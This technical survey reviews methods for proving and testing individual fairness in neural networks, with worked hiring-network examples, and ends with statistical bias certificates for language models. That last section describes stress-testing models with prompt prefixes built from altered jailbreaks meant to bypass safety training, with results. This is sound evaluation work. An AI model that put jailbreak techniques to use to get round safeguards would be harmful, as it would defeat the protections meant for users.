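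The distance condition is also curved, and the method replaces it with a box that contains every permitted difference. This can be a much cruder approximation. In 36 dimensions, a corner of the box can be √36 = 6 times as far away as the condition allows. Both approximations only enlarge the set of possible solutions, so the bound remains valid but may be too high. A pair that the solver returns may therefore not be a real counterexample, and one still has to check that the two people are similar enough and run the real network on them.

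Benussi and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers and widths from 8 to 64 units, trained without the protected attributes. They gave the solver 180 seconds for each problem. For the census and crime data, they report that the upper bound on the gap in predicted probability between similar individuals exceeded 0.5 with a similarity allowance of only 0.25. Two individuals with a gap that large would receive different labels, because their probabilities would lie on opposite sides of 0.5, but an upper bound does not prove that such a pair exists.

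They also tried networks with two hidden layers of up to 2,048 units each, far larger than any network in Fairify's tests. The certified gap grew with network size. They think this is mainly because the solver had more left to do when time ran out, so the result does not show that larger networks are less fair.

The same method can make a network fairer during training. For each person in the training data, the solver finds a similar person whose score differs most, and training reduces the gap between their scores. The results below use a similarity allowance of 0.2. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two classes.

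| Data | Training | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Ordinary | 83.1% | 71.8% | 0.848 |
| Census | With MILP | 71.5% | 76.1% | 0.006 |
| Credit default | Ordinary | 81.7% | 64.8% | 0.230 |
| Credit default | With MILP | 77.9% | 69.9% | 0.008 |
| German credit | Ordinary | 75.1% | 62.3% | 0.090 |
| German credit | With MILP | 68.5% | 71.9% | 0.002 |

The certified gaps shrank by a factor of 29 to 141, but plain accuracy also fell by 4 to 12 percentage points. Always predicting the more common class would be right about 76%, 78% and 70% of the time on these datasets, so by plain accuracy the fairer networks are no better than a constant answer. They are still useful, because a constant answer has a balanced accuracy of only 50%. Training also took much longer, at 121 minutes instead of 21 seconds for a census network with eight hidden units.

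### Correcting predictions one person at a time

The problem becomes much smaller if one of the two people is known. Dijkstra took a network that detects car insurance fraud, with hidden layers of 25, 15 and 10 units, and searched for the smallest change to each of 100 cases that would reverse its label. The smallest was a change in age of about two years. But the search could change any input, including the make of the car, and it changed the person's sex in only one of the 100 cases. The result is therefore more a measure of robustness than of discrimination.

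Mohammadi and colleagues change only the protected attributes and use the search to correct predictions. When an applicant arrives, the solver looks for other members of the applicant's counterfactual set who would receive the opposite label. The applicant then gets the more common label in the set. Everyone in the set has the same majority label, so the corrected predictions satisfy the equal-label definition even if the network's own predictions do not.

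Their printed algorithm, however, mishandles tied votes. It keeps the network's label for a person if fewer than half of the set have the opposite label, and otherwise reverses it. In the hiring network, the woman with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience gets the job and the man does not. They are the only two people in their set, so exactly half of it has the opposite label in each case, and the algorithm reverses both labels, rejecting the woman and hiring the man. The paper's definition avoids this by giving everyone in a tie the positive label, and the paper's proof of fairness relies on that definition. Any software based on the algorithm needs the same rule.

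Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on networks with three hidden layers of 16 units. They also retrained the networks on counterexamples from the solver. They used a newer version of the census data with five protected attributes, including age and native country.

| | German credit | Census | Law school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected combinations | 456 | 212,380 | 6 |
| Test cases with a counterexample | 29.8% | 89.4% | 41.2% |
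| Predictions the vote would change | 8.9% | 24.4% | 17.5% |
| Accuracy of the original network | 76.7% | 81.6% | 82.7% |
| Accuracy with the vote | 74.2% | 73.2% | 74.4% |
| Accuracy with retraining and the vote | 75.3% | 79.5% | 84.1% |
| Time with the vote | 0.45 s | 119.64 s | 0.39 s |
| Time with retraining and the vote | 0.39 s | 10.20 s | 0.30 s |

The vote alone removed most of the law school network's advantage over always giving the more common answer, which is right 73.0% of the time. Retraining restored the accuracy and reduced the share of census cases with a counterexample from 89.4% to 15.3%. The vote is still necessary for a guarantee, because retraining does not remove every violation.

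The vote may not need a solver. Mohammadi and colleagues report that trying all 212,380 combinations took an average of 71.5 seconds per person, compared with 9.15 seconds for their method. But one run of this small network takes only about 2,200 multiplications, so trying every combination takes fewer than 500 million. A computer that processes the combinations in batches can do this in about a second. The solver has a clearer advantage when a protected attribute is continuous, or when both people are unknown and there is no finite list to try.

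The corrected label also depends only on the unprotected attributes, so a network that never receives the protected ones could in principle give the same answers without a vote. Mohammadi and colleagues found such networks less accurate, at 70.3%, 78.9% and 74.2% on the three datasets. However, they matched these networks' training to the retraining stage, which used only 1% of the census data and 2% of the law school data, while the comparison networks had already been fully trained before that stage.

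## Proof by bounding outputs, and networks trained or repaired to be fair

SMT and MILP solvers may have to work out whether each unit is on or off, which becomes slow as a network grows. Calculating a sound bound for a whole region of people takes much less computation. This bound is an interval that contains every score they could receive, though it may be wider than the true range of scores.

Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, calculates one interval for each protected group. If sex is the protected attribute, it bounds the scores of all the women in a region and, separately, the scores of all the men. If both intervals lie on the same side of the decision threshold, everyone in the region gets the same label, so FairQuant certifies the region as fair. If they lie on opposite sides, every woman gets a different label from her male counterpart, so the network treats everyone in the region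 unfairly. If either interval contains the threshold, the region is undecided, and FairQuant splits it in two and checks each half. With more than two groups, FairQuant certifies a region only if all the intervals lie on the same side.

### Bounding the hiring network

The simplest bounding method passes only each neuron's lower and upper limits to the next layer. For women in the hiring network, h₁ lies between 2 and 16 and h₂ between 0 and 1.8, so the score 0.2h₁ − h₂ lies between −1.4 and 3.2. This range is too wide because its lower end combines the smallest h₁, which requires no experience, with the largest h₂, which requires five years.

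FairQuant instead writes each bound as a formula in the inputs, so that effects of the same input can partly cancel. The formula for h₁ is exact because that unit is always on. The unit h₂ can be on or off, so FairQuant encloses it between two parallel lines. For women, the sum s inside h₂ lies between −1 and 1.8, and

0.643s ≤ h₂ ≤ 0.643s + 0.643,

where 0.643 is 1.8/2.8. Substituting this into the output gives

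0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃ − 0.643 ≤ o ≤ 0.529x₁ − 0.017x₃.

A woman's score therefore lies between −0.20 and 2.64, and a man's between −0.80 and 2.37. The true ranges are −0.20 to 2.52 and −0.80 to 2.24, so these bounds are almost exact, but the domain is still undecided. Only splitting the domain can help, because the network hires some women in it and rejects others, and tighter bounds would not change that.

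FairQuant multiplies the largest effect that one unit of each attribute can have on the network's score by that attribute's range, then splits the attribute with the largest product. The product is 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 for the interview score and 0.24 × 5 = 1.2 for experience, so FairQuant splits the interview score first.

| Interview scores in the region | Women's bounds | Men's bounds | Result | Share of pairs |
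|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | −0.20 to 2.64 | −0.80 to 2.37 | Undecided | 100% |
| 4 and 5 | 1.49 to 2.65 | 1.00 to 2.36 | Certified | 40% |
| 1 to 3 | −0.20 to 1.65 | −0.80 to 1.20 | Undecided | 60% |
| 3 | 1.00 to 1.62 | 0.40 to 1.20 | Certified | 20% |
| 1 and 2 | −0.20 to 1.13 | −0.80 to 0.60 | Undecided | 40% |

Two splits certify 18 of the 30 pairs, or 60%. Splitting until every region held a single pair would raise the certified share to 80%. Five of the other six pairs would count as unfair. The sixth would stay undecided, because the man's score is exactly 0 and FairQuant counts a score as a rejection only if its upper bound is below 0.

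### What a certified share means

The certified share is a lower bound, like the fairness score that Xie and colleagues compute, because an undecided region may contain many more fair pairs. In the hiring network, the certified share rises from 40% to 60% and then to the true figure of 80%.

The bound holds only if every combination of inputs counts equally. If 90% of real applicants had an interview score of 1 or 2, the proof that covers 60% of possible pairs would cover only 10% of actual applicants. Kim and colleagues assume a uniform distribution but note that the method could use another. *Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (2023) describes one way to do this, by integrating a probability density over each region. The percentage then depends on an estimate of the population, but the proof for each region holds regardless of that estimate.

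Bounding each group's scores separately also limits FairQuant. A network that ignores sex and hires everyone with more than three years of experience, measured continuously, is perfectly fair. But any region that extends to both sides of three years contains both hired and rejected people, so FairQuant cannot certify it. Splitting makes the undecided strip thinner but does not remove it. Bounding the difference between the two copies, as Fukuda and colleagues do, would certify this network at once.

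### FairQuant's results

Kim and colleagues tested FairQuant on 32 networks. They took 25 from Fairify's collection and trained the other seven on COMPAS data, with up to 10,000 hidden units. In every network the protected attribute had two values, such as white and non-white. FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks and took at most about eight minutes per network. The share of inputs it certified as fair ranged from 19.12% to 99.80%. Fairify found counterexamples in 20 of the 32 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes for each.

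| Network | Certified by Fairify | Certified by FairQuant | FairQuant's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| German credit (GC3) | 2.98% | 58.44% | 6.77 s |
| German credit (GC4) | 99.00% | 99.65% | 0.29 s |
| German credit (GC5) | 0% | 99.80% | 1.24 s |
| Bank (BM6) | 69.41% | 96.44% | 0.44 s |
| Census (AC1) | 0.03% | 90.68% | 3.23 s |
| Census (AC5) | 0% | 19.12% | 4 min |
| COMPAS, 10,000 units | 0% | 97.59% | 101.25 s |

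Some of this advantage comes from how the two tools divide the domain. Fairify divides it into fixed parts in advance and cannot certify a part that contains even one violation. In GC3 it found violations in 194 of 201 parts, so it could not have certified more than 3.5% however long it ran. FairQuant keeps splitting, so it can certify the fair people around a violation. Kim and colleagues calculated Fairify's certified percentages themselves, because Biswas and Rajan did not design the tool to produce them. The results for AC1 and GC5 are better evidence of a difference in speed, because Fairify ran out of time with nearly every part still undecided.

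FairQuant's results on the seven COMPAS networks are weaker evidence of how it handles large networks than the networks' size suggests. For each network, dividing the number of counterexamples by 625 gives the reported unfair share (17 counterexamples give 2.72%, and 11 give 1.76%). The domain therefore probably contains only 625 pairs, and running the network 1,250 times would check them all. That should take only seconds, even for a network with 10,000 units. A small domain would also explain why FairQuant left nothing undecided in these networks.

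In the other 25 networks, FairQuant found no region in which everyone was treated unfairly, although it found 71,012 counterexamples in AC5 alone. After 15 splits, it starts testing up to ten random pairs in each region. If the two members of any pair get different predictions, it stops splitting and leaves the region undecided. Otherwise, it stops after 20 splits. Higher limits would probably raise the certified shares but take longer.

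An earlier tool, Libra, also combined bounds with splitting. According to Kim and colleagues, its preliminary analysis requires so much computation that a network with 20 hidden units takes several hours, even on several processors.

### Building fairness in during training

Bounds can also guide training. Certified training adds a bound on unfairness to the quantity that training minimises, so that the network learns to be both accurate and easier to certify. *CertiFair* applies this to equal labels over the whole input domain, in two versions. In the stricter version, two people count as similar if their protected attributes differ and their numerical attributes differ slightly. In the other, only their protected attributes may differ. Training minimises

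(1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × B,

where B is an upper bound on the score gap and λ sets how much fairness counts.

However, B limits the gap between any two people in the domain, not just similar ones, because the derivation drops the similarity condition. In the hiring network, the largest gap between any two applicants is 2.52 − (−0.80) = 3.32, whereas the largest gap between a woman and her male counterpart is 0.6. *CertiFair* proves that a network is fair if B reaches 0, but this happens only if the network gives everyone the same score. In practice, the penalty pulls all scores closer together. It probably reduces the effect of protected attributes more than that of useful ones, because the prediction loss penalizes changes that reduce accuracy. The certificate comes from a verifier that checks the network after training.

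The results below are for the version in which only protected attributes may differ. The certified share is the percentage of category combinations, such as one occupation with one education level, for which the verifier proved that no counterexample exists.

| Data | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Certified, ordinary | Certified, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | 84.55% | 82.33% | 1.77% | 97.86% |
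| German credit | 75.30% | 72.66% | 14.81% | 92.59% |
| COMPAS | 68.30% | 65.08% | 47.22% | 100% |
| Law school | 87.60% | 84.90% | 34.16% | 70.10% |

These are large gains for a loss of about three percentage points or less, though the networks were small, with two hidden layers of 20 or 30 units. Only the COMPAS network has a certificate for its whole domain.

Under the stricter version, the certified share for the census network reached 100%, with 82.34% accuracy. As with the one-year allowance for experience, chains of similar people stop the label from depending on any continuous attribute that the allowance covers. The network can still use categories such as education or occupation. On the law school data, the stricter version reduced accuracy from 87.60% to 79.92%, and the certified share was only 51.87%. The share of people given the positive label fell from 21.5% to 9.1%.

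Zhang and Sun aim to make verification after training unnecessary. They claim that the trained network gives each x the same label for every combination of protected values. Training starts from a small random network that Fairify has certified, and then uses randomised response. Each time training uses a person's record, it randomly keeps the protected value or replaces it with another. If it replaces sex half the time, the recorded value gives no information about the person, so on average using it doesn't improve the network's predictions.

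Zhang and Sun's main theorem, however, shows only that the network is "expected" to stay fair after an update. The relevant weight changes average out to zero, but any particular sample can still push a weight away from zero. For example, a network might have the score o = x + wt, where t is −1 for women and 1 for men, the threshold is 0, and w starts at 0. If one update moves w to 0.01, a woman and a man with x = 0.005 score −0.005 and 0.015, so they get different labels. Zhang and Sun also show that large deviations become less likely as the sample grows, but this network gives women and men equal labels over a continuous domain only if w stays exactly 0.

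The certificates therefore cover the six starting networks, not the trained ones. Zhang and Sun tested the trained networks by changing the protected attribute of each person in the held-out data. No label changed in any of nine combinations of dataset and attribute. With ordinary training, between 25.60% and 96.80% of people kept their label. Average accuracy fell only from 80.8% to 80.2%, although on COMPAS it fell from 72.5% to 67.8%. These test results are excellent, but they do not prove fairness for people outside the test data. It is also unclear what randomised response adds to leaving out the protected attribute, which guarantees equal labels.

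### Repairing a trained network

Repair starts from a network that already discriminates and changes as little of it as possible. *Efficient Counterexample-Guided Fairness Verification and Repair of Neural Networks* (Fayyazi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents FaVeR, a tool that alternates between proof and repair. A solver first searches the whole domain for a counterexample. If it finds one, FaVeR picks out the units that respond most differently to the two people in the counterexample and adjusts the weights leading into those units, beginning with the output layer. It reverses any change that lowers accuracy too much, then runs the solver again.

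FaVeR counts a network as fair if it gives similar individuals the same label, with an allowance for similarity that was 0.01 in the experiments. Only the solver's last run can guarantee that a repaired network is fair. Fayyazi and colleagues prove that a small enough adjustment narrows the gap for the current counterexample and that the procedure eventually stops, but not that it stops with a fair network. It may reach its limit on repairs first. In their experiments, the solver found violations in 23 of 26 networks and proved the other three fair. They report that it found no violations after repair, and that repair lowered accuracy by at most 2.3 percentage points.

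Other parts of the paper make these certificates hard to rely on. The printed formula requires at least one protected attribute to be the same for both people, when it should require at least one to differ, but this is probably a misprint, since the text states the condition correctly. The measurements are harder to explain. In one repaired census network (AC2), 5.31% of randomly sampled similar pairs still received different labels, as did 1.67% in AC4, a census network that the solver had certified without any repair. Both figures should be 0 if the networks meet the definition, unless the sampling used a looser notion of similarity.

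Some of the repaired networks may also be giving everyone the same answer. All five German credit networks ended with an accuracy of exactly 69.33%, and four of the five bank networks ended with 86.88%. The update rule could cause this because, as printed, it lowers every weight leading into a selected unit. If that unit is a network's single output, everyone's score falls or stays the same, because the ReLU values feeding it are never negative. The definition can also force a constant label if it has an allowance on every unprotected attribute and all of those attributes are continuous. Not every repaired network gives a constant answer, since several census networks kept an accuracy of about 84%, well above what a constant answer would achieve.

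Ma and colleagues offer a narrower guarantee. Their tool, ProF, takes 100 people from the training data and ensures that everyone in each person's counterfactual set gets the same label, but the proof does not cover anyone outside these 100 sets. ProF can handle several protected attributes at once and can also allow small differences in other attributes, such as one hour of work per week.

ProF first bounds the values in the last hidden layer for each set and retrains the earlier layers to narrow these intervals, using up to 500 training records to preserve accuracy. Everyone in a set would receive the same score if every interval shrank to a single point, but this rarely happens, so ProF then changes the output layer. A MILP solver finds the smallest total change to that layer's weights and constant such that, in each set, either the lower bound on the score is at least 0 or the upper bound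 is below 0.

Tighter bounds allow smaller changes to the weights. In Ma and colleagues' example, the score is 1 − 0.1h₁ − 0.1h₂, and the repair must keep it from falling below 0. Simple interval bounds give h₁ + h₂ an upper limit of 28, so both weights must move from −0.1 to about −0.036. Bounds written as formulas in the inputs lower that limit to 19.6, so moving the weights to −0.051 is enough. The true maximum is 16, so −0.0625 would be enough if the bounds were exact.

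We can work through the second step by hand for one pair from the hiring network, the woman and man with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience. The network outputs 0.12 for her and −0.48 for him. The smallest repair lowers the weight on h₁ from 0.2 to just under 0.179, which moves her output just below 0, so the employer rejects both. Hiring both would take a change nearly four times as large. Requiring equal labels doesn't determine which label people should get, so the smallest repair may be to withdraw an offer.

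This repair also creates a new violation. Before the repair, a man and a woman with an interview score of 2 and three years of experience both got the job. Now the man's score falls from 0.12 to −0.05, while the woman's stays positive. The network has six flipped pairs both before and after the repair. A larger repair set and the retraining in the first step make new violations less likely but do not rule them out. A guarantee around known people can also fall well short of a global one. In *CertiFair*'s experiments, the verifier certified one census network around every training record, but for only 66% of the combinations of categories in the full domain.

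Ma and colleagues tested how well their repairs carried over to other people on nine combinations of dataset and protected attribute. The table shows the average share of people whose label changed under some change to the protected attribute.

| People checked | Before repair | After repair | Covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100 repair cases | 9.22% | 0% | Yes |
| The full dataset | 10.56% | 0.43% | Only the repair cases |
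| 100,000 random inputs | 4.79% | 0.33% | No |

Repair with ProF lowered accuracy by 2.27 percentage points on average and took about 18 seconds. Retraining on records with an altered protected attribute lowered accuracy slightly less, by 1.81 points, but left 4.13% of the full dataset with unfair labels. With two protected attributes, ProF reduced the average share of the full dataset with unfair labels from 26.26% to 1.85%. The remaining violations are easier to find with tools designed to search for them. Ma and colleagues ran four such tools on the original and repaired networks, and on average the tools found 5% to 16% as many violations after repair as before.

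## Testing by search and sampling

Ma and colleagues tested their repaired networks on random inputs and with four tools that search for violations. The tools find counterexamples, but their results don't show how often violations occur, because they concentrate on parts of the input space where violations are likely. Random sampling estimates that rate in a stated population, with a confidence level, but it can easily miss rare violations.

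Themis, the tool that Galhotra and colleagues built, uses random sampling. Its user chooses a confidence level and a margin of error, and Themis keeps testing until its estimate is precise enough. By the usual formula, an estimate of a rate p from n tests has a 95% margin of error of

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With a rate of 20%, as in the hiring network, 246 tests give a margin of error of five percentage points. Themis can also search for every set of attributes whose discrimination score exceeds a chosen level. If the score for sex alone exceeds that level, the score for sex and race together must too, so Themis doesn't need to test the pair. Such shortcuts reduce the number of tests by a factor of 100 to 1,000.

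### From random tests to guided search

Most later tools search in two phases, as Chen and colleagues (2022) explain in a survey of fairness testing. A global phase searches the whole input domain for initial violations. A local phase then makes small changes to the unprotected attributes of those inputs to find more. The reasoning is that networks tend to treat similar inputs similarly, so violations should lie close together. Aequitas, the first of these tools, makes random choices in both phases.

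ADF replaces the random choices with gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input would raise or lower the network's output. It follows the gradient towards the decision threshold, where even a small effect of the protected attribute can flip the label. In the hiring network, suppose the search starts from the pair with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience, whose outputs are 2.20 and 1.60. One interview point changes the output by 0.6 there and one year of experience by only 0.16, so lowering the interview score reaches the threshold fastest. After three steps, the interview score is 2 and the outputs are 0.40 and −0.20, so the pair is a violation.

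A simple local search could now change one attribute by one step at a time and continue only from violations. It would find the pair with an interview score of 2 and four years of experience, then stop. The other four violations all have an interview score of 1, and the search cannot reach them from the first two. The violations a search finds therefore depend on where it starts, so these tools use many starting points.

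NeuronFair finds the network units whose values differ most when the protected attribute changes, then searches for inputs that make that difference larger. LIMI, another tool in the survey, addresses implausible counterexamples by using a generative model to keep the search close to realistic inputs.

In most of these tools, the basic feedback is whether a label flips. Most small changes to a person don't affect this result, so it gives the search little direction. DICE, from Monjezi and colleagues, instead counts the clusters among the scores of all K versions of a person, the same count that underlies its information measure. This count can rise step by step, and when it doesn't change, the search can still improve the distance between clusters.

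In the global phase, DICE picks two versions of the person from the largest cluster, because that cluster is the most likely to split. It calculates the gradient for each version and changes the unprotected attributes for which both gradients point the same way. If the number of clusters or the distance between them grows, DICE starts a local search that tries to move the lowest and highest clusters further apart.

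This feedback is smoother, but it steers the search towards large score gaps, which can occur without a change of label. ADF moves towards the threshold, so it suits the equal-label definition better, while DICE suits the score-gap definition and k.

Within an hour, the largest number of clusters DICE had found for the census network rose from about 14 to 36. On average, only six of its 230,593 test cases had the highest count, so a developer could examine those first. DICE also uses its test cases to find units that contribute to the discrimination. Switching off one unit in the second layer of the census network reduced the average number of clusters from 22.7 to 18.2 and accuracy from 88.2% to 85%.

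### What a count of violations measures

Monjezi and colleagues ran four tools for 15 minutes each on the census network, with sex as the protected attribute, and averaged the results over ten runs. The success rate is the share of inputs tried in the local phase that were violations.

| Tool | Violations found | Local success rate | Time to first violation | Time to 1,000 violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
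| Aequitas | 10,400 | 10.3% | 0.02 s | 88.5 s |
| ADF | 18,200 | 18.3% | 0.5 s | 52.1 s |
| NeuronFair | 21,600 | 19.5% | 0.05 s | 38.8 s |
| DICE | 79,000 | 74.0% | 0.5 s | 9.8 s |

DICE found nearly four times as many violations as the next best tool. All four tools searched the same network, so the differences come from the tools. Dividing each tool's violation count by its success rate suggests that each tried between about 99,000 and 111,000 inputs. DICE found more violations mainly because a larger share of its inputs revealed them, not because it tried inputs much faster. The success rates of 10% and 74% do not estimate how often the network discriminates, because no tool chose its inputs to represent a population.

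The count also depends on how fast the network and the search run. In the same 15 minutes, DICE found 6,200 violations in a network trained on medical spending data with 137 attributes. Its success rate was 67.9%, not much lower than for the census network, but it had time to try only about 9,000 inputs. A developer who compared 6,200 with the census network's 79,000 might wrongly conclude that the medical network was about 13 times fairer. Many of the violations may also be nearly identical, because the local phase generates them from one another.

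Violation counts are more informative when the tool, time limit and architecture stay the same, as when comparing one network before and after repair. Even then, a repair that moved violations to inputs the tool rarely tests would lower the count. One violation is enough to refute a claim of fairness, so for that purpose the time to find one matters more than the count. Across all datasets, Aequitas took 0.03 seconds on average to find its first violation, and DICE took 1.46 seconds. Finding no violations does not prove that a network is fair, and Monjezi and colleagues acknowledge that DICE can miss them.

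### What a clean random sample proves

A random sample without violations provides evidence of fairness, because we can calculate how often an unfair network would produce one. If 20% of pairs are unfair, ten random pairs contain no violation with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. FairQuant tests up to ten random pairs in a region to decide whether to stop splitting it. These tests affect the share of the input space that FairQuant leaves undecided, but its certificates do not depend on them.

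The usual margin of error is misleading when no test finds a violation, because the estimated rate is 0 and the formula above gives a margin of 0, however few tests there were. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding no violation in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the exact 95% upper bound, which is roughly 3/n, or 0.03% for 10,000 tests.

A low violation rate falls short of a certificate because a domain with a dozen attributes can easily contain 435 trillion possible people. Even a rate of 0.03% would allow about 130 billion violations. Ruling out even a single violation with 95% confidence would take about 1.3 quadrillion random tests. Testing everyone in the domain once would take a third as many tests and give a certain answer.

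For each of 25 networks, Huang and colleagues drew 100 random people from the dataset, changed each person's protected attribute at random and checked whether the label flipped, repeating this for 100 rounds. They reported a flip rate of 0% for six networks, but Fairify found a counterexample in five of those six. Both results can be true because the sample covers people like those in the dataset, while Fairify's solver searches the whole domain.

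A bound on the rate of discrimination is more useful when it covers people who apply. Galhotra and colleagues call discrimination measured on such a restricted population "apparent discrimination". If a lender draws 10,000 people at random from its recent applicants, runs the network on every version of each person and finds no label flips, it can be 95% confident that at most 0.03% of such applicants are affected. A single counterexample, such as one involving two 89-year-olds who work 59 hours a week, doesn't provide this bound.

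The lender has to run every version, because a single random change can miss a violation. If a network treats just one of 90 protected combinations differently, two combinations picked at random include that one only 2.2% of the time. The bound also becomes unreliable if the applicants change, for example after an advertising campaign in another region. The violation rate in a small group may also be higher than the overall bound. If only 100 of the 10,000 applicants come from one minority, finding no violations among them gives an upper bound of about 3% for that group, not 0.03%.

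### When testing becomes proof

PyFair's tests can together prove a network fair, because its solver chooses inputs for each test that follow a new path through the two-copy network. PyFair keeps every untried branch in a queue. For each branch, the solver either finds inputs that take it or proves that none exist. The comparison of the two labels is also a branch, so PyFair cannot miss a violation on a path it has fully explored. If the queue empties without a violation, the network is fair over the encoded domain.

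Huang and colleagues ran PyFair on 17 of the benchmark networks with two or three protected attributes at once. It found violations in 15 and reached no verdict on the other two, both trained on German credit data. It never proved a standard benchmark network fair by exhausting its paths. Most of these networks are unfair, so no such proof was possible for them. PyFair completed proofs only for two of the five credit networks that Huang and colleagues had altered so that age had no effect. One proof needed 410 answers from the solver and the other 2,062.

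PyFair is more useful for checking networks that seem to have improved. Developers can correct the violations found by ADF or a related tool, EIDIG, and retrain the network on them. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, retraining reduced the sampled rate of label flips in a census network from 9.33% to between 1.00% and 2.61%. PyFair still found a violation in all three retrained networks, although each search took four to seven hours.

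Chen and colleagues also describe solver-based tools for software whose internals the tester cannot see. One of them, MLCheck, trains a simpler model to imitate the software and uses Z3 to look for violations in the imitation. The tester can check any counterexample by running the original software. But a proof about the imitation would not apply to the original, because the two may behave differently on inputs that haven't been compared.

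### Estimating the worst case

Testers can also use a sample to estimate how large score gaps might become. *Fairness Testing through Extreme Value Theory* (Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2025) uses a branch of statistics that deals with rare events, such as record summer temperatures. Under fairly general conditions, the largest value in a big sample follows one of a known family of distributions. Fitting such a distribution to the largest gaps seen so far lets testers predict larger ones.

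One method calculates how much each sampled person's score would rise if the protected attribute changed. It then fits a distribution to the largest of these values, up to 50 per group. If there are too few extreme cases, a generative model creates more people who resemble those in the data. The fitted distribution has location, scale and shape parameters. A negative shape means the values have a finite maximum. If the shape is near zero, larger values become exponentially rarer without a fixed limit, so predictions are possible only over a limited number of future cases. If the shape is clearly positive, the method makes no prediction.

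In the census example, changing race raised the scores of black people by 0.03 on average and lowered those of white people by 0.04. The method predicts much larger extremes among the next 1,000 people in each group, with the largest rise being 0.42 for a black person and 0.14 for a white person.

An established method for reducing group unfairness made these extremes worse. It reduced the difference in error rates between the groups from 0.05 to 0.02 and lowered accuracy by about 2%. But the largest rise expected among the next 2,000 people went from 0.47 to 0.81 for black people and from 0.16 to 0.95 for white people, which neither an average nor a group measure would have shown.

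The method predicts that gaps of the stated size will occur, so its predictions are not upper bounds. If the shape is negative, the fitted distribution has a finite maximum, equal to the location minus the scale divided by the shape, but this maximum may not be a useful bound either. The printed estimates for black people give 0.28 + 0.08/0.08 = 1.28, although a gap between two probabilities cannot exceed 1.

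Monjezi, Kreinovich and colleagues report that the method worked in 76 of 80 cases (95%), meaning that the fitted distribution passed their checks and allowed a prediction. They did not know the true maximum, so they could not check the predictions against it. A MILP solver could test the method directly on a small network by calculating the largest gap within a chosen region. They point out that the method may not be valid for people unlike those in the training data.

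Their headline measure can also miss individual unfairness, because it subtracts one group's expected extreme from the other's and can be near zero when both groups have severe cases. The two extremes are more informative when reported separately. For a random forest, a different type of classifier, trained on the census data, the expected extremes were 0.54 for white people and 0.55 for black people. The difference is 0.01, well below the 0.05 that they count as discrimination, even though changing race could move a person's score by more than half the scale.

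### Statistical certificates for language models

Large language models are too big for the solvers and bounding methods that work on small classifiers. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) note that such verifiers need a model's weights, which many companies keep secret, and that their bounds become too loose in large models. There are also about 10^10,000 possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Attackers can always find some prompt that produces a biased answer, so a claim that every prompt gets an unbiased answer would probably be false. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore estimate the probability of an unbiased answer and call the result a certificate.

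LLMCert-B starts with prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as two requests to complete the same sentence about a profession, one for a man and one for a woman. It puts the same random prefix before both prompts, and an automatic detector judges whether the two answers show bias. LLMCert-B then repeats this with 50 random prefixes and uses the number of unbiased results to calculate a 95% confidence interval with the Clopper–Pearson method (1934), a two-sided version of the exact bound above.

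Some prefixes are random tokens, while others combine and alter known jailbreaks, which are texts written to bypass a model's safety training. The table shows average results over 250 pairs of prompts for four models from 2023 and 2024.

| Model | Unbiased with one fixed jailbreak | Bounds with mixed jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 22% to 42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.2% | 44% to 67% |
| GPT-4 | 99.9% | 80% to 96% |
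| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 92% to 100% |

GPT-4 seemed almost free of bias with the fixed jailbreak, but variations on it produced biased answers much more often. Testing a distribution of prompts can therefore reveal weaknesses that a fixed benchmark misses. Some of the good results came from refusals to answer, which the detector treats as unbiased.

The best possible result from 50 samples is an interval from about 93% to 100%, since 0.025^(1/50) ≈ 0.929. Many of the published averages are at or close to this limit, so they are compatible both with a model that never gives a biased answer and with one that does so 7% of the time. Raising the lower bound to 99% would take 368 samples without a biased answer. The intervals bound the rate at which the detector finds no bias. The detector agreed with human judgements of bias in only 76% of cases, so this rate may differ from the rate of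 unbiased answers by much more than the width of the interval.

A solver proof holds for every input in the domain, provided that the encoding and the solver are correct. A statistical certificate allows exceptions and applies only to inputs drawn from the stated distribution. Its confidence level describes how reliable the procedure is over many uses. Of 250 certificates at 95% confidence, we should expect up to about 12 to be wrong about the true probability.

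Selective reporting can also invalidate the confidence level. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions of a network, each with a true violation rate of 0.03%, on 10,000 random inputs. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no violations, so the chance that at least one shows none is 64%. If the developer reports only that version, the claim of 95% confidence is false. A valid proof for one network remains valid no matter how many others failed.

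The same research group extended the approach in *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a programming language for describing distributions of prompts and certifying a model's behaviour on them. It can express the earlier test for demographic bias as well as tests of privacy and safety. The group argues that statistical certification that treats models as black boxes "provides the strongest attainable guarantees for real-world deployments". This is plausible for models available only through an online service, but stronger guarantees are possible in some other cases.

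*BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier that calculates guaranteed bounds on a model's risk for each prompt. Sampling is needed only to generalise from those prompts to a wider distribution. Using 300 prompts per task, the paper established with 95% confidence that each of five models was risky on at least 42% of the adversarial prompts in a privacy test. Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues use this verifier in one of their privacy experiments.

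*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) criticises the Clopper–Pearson method because its lower bound on the probability of harm is 0 when no harmful answer appears in the sample, so it cannot establish that harmful answers are possible. The bounds can also jump as samples accumulate. For instance, the upper bound on the rate of bias is about 7% after 50 unbiased answers, but it rises to about 10% if the next answer is biased.

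Individual fairness is also harder to test in language models because their output is usually partly random. A classifier with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, so if changing only the protected attribute changes the label, that attribute mattered. A single difference between a language model's answers doesn't prove this, since the answers can differ even when the prompts are identical. *Quantifying Fairness in LLMs Beyond Tokens* (2025) therefore tests whether answers vary more between groups than within the same group.

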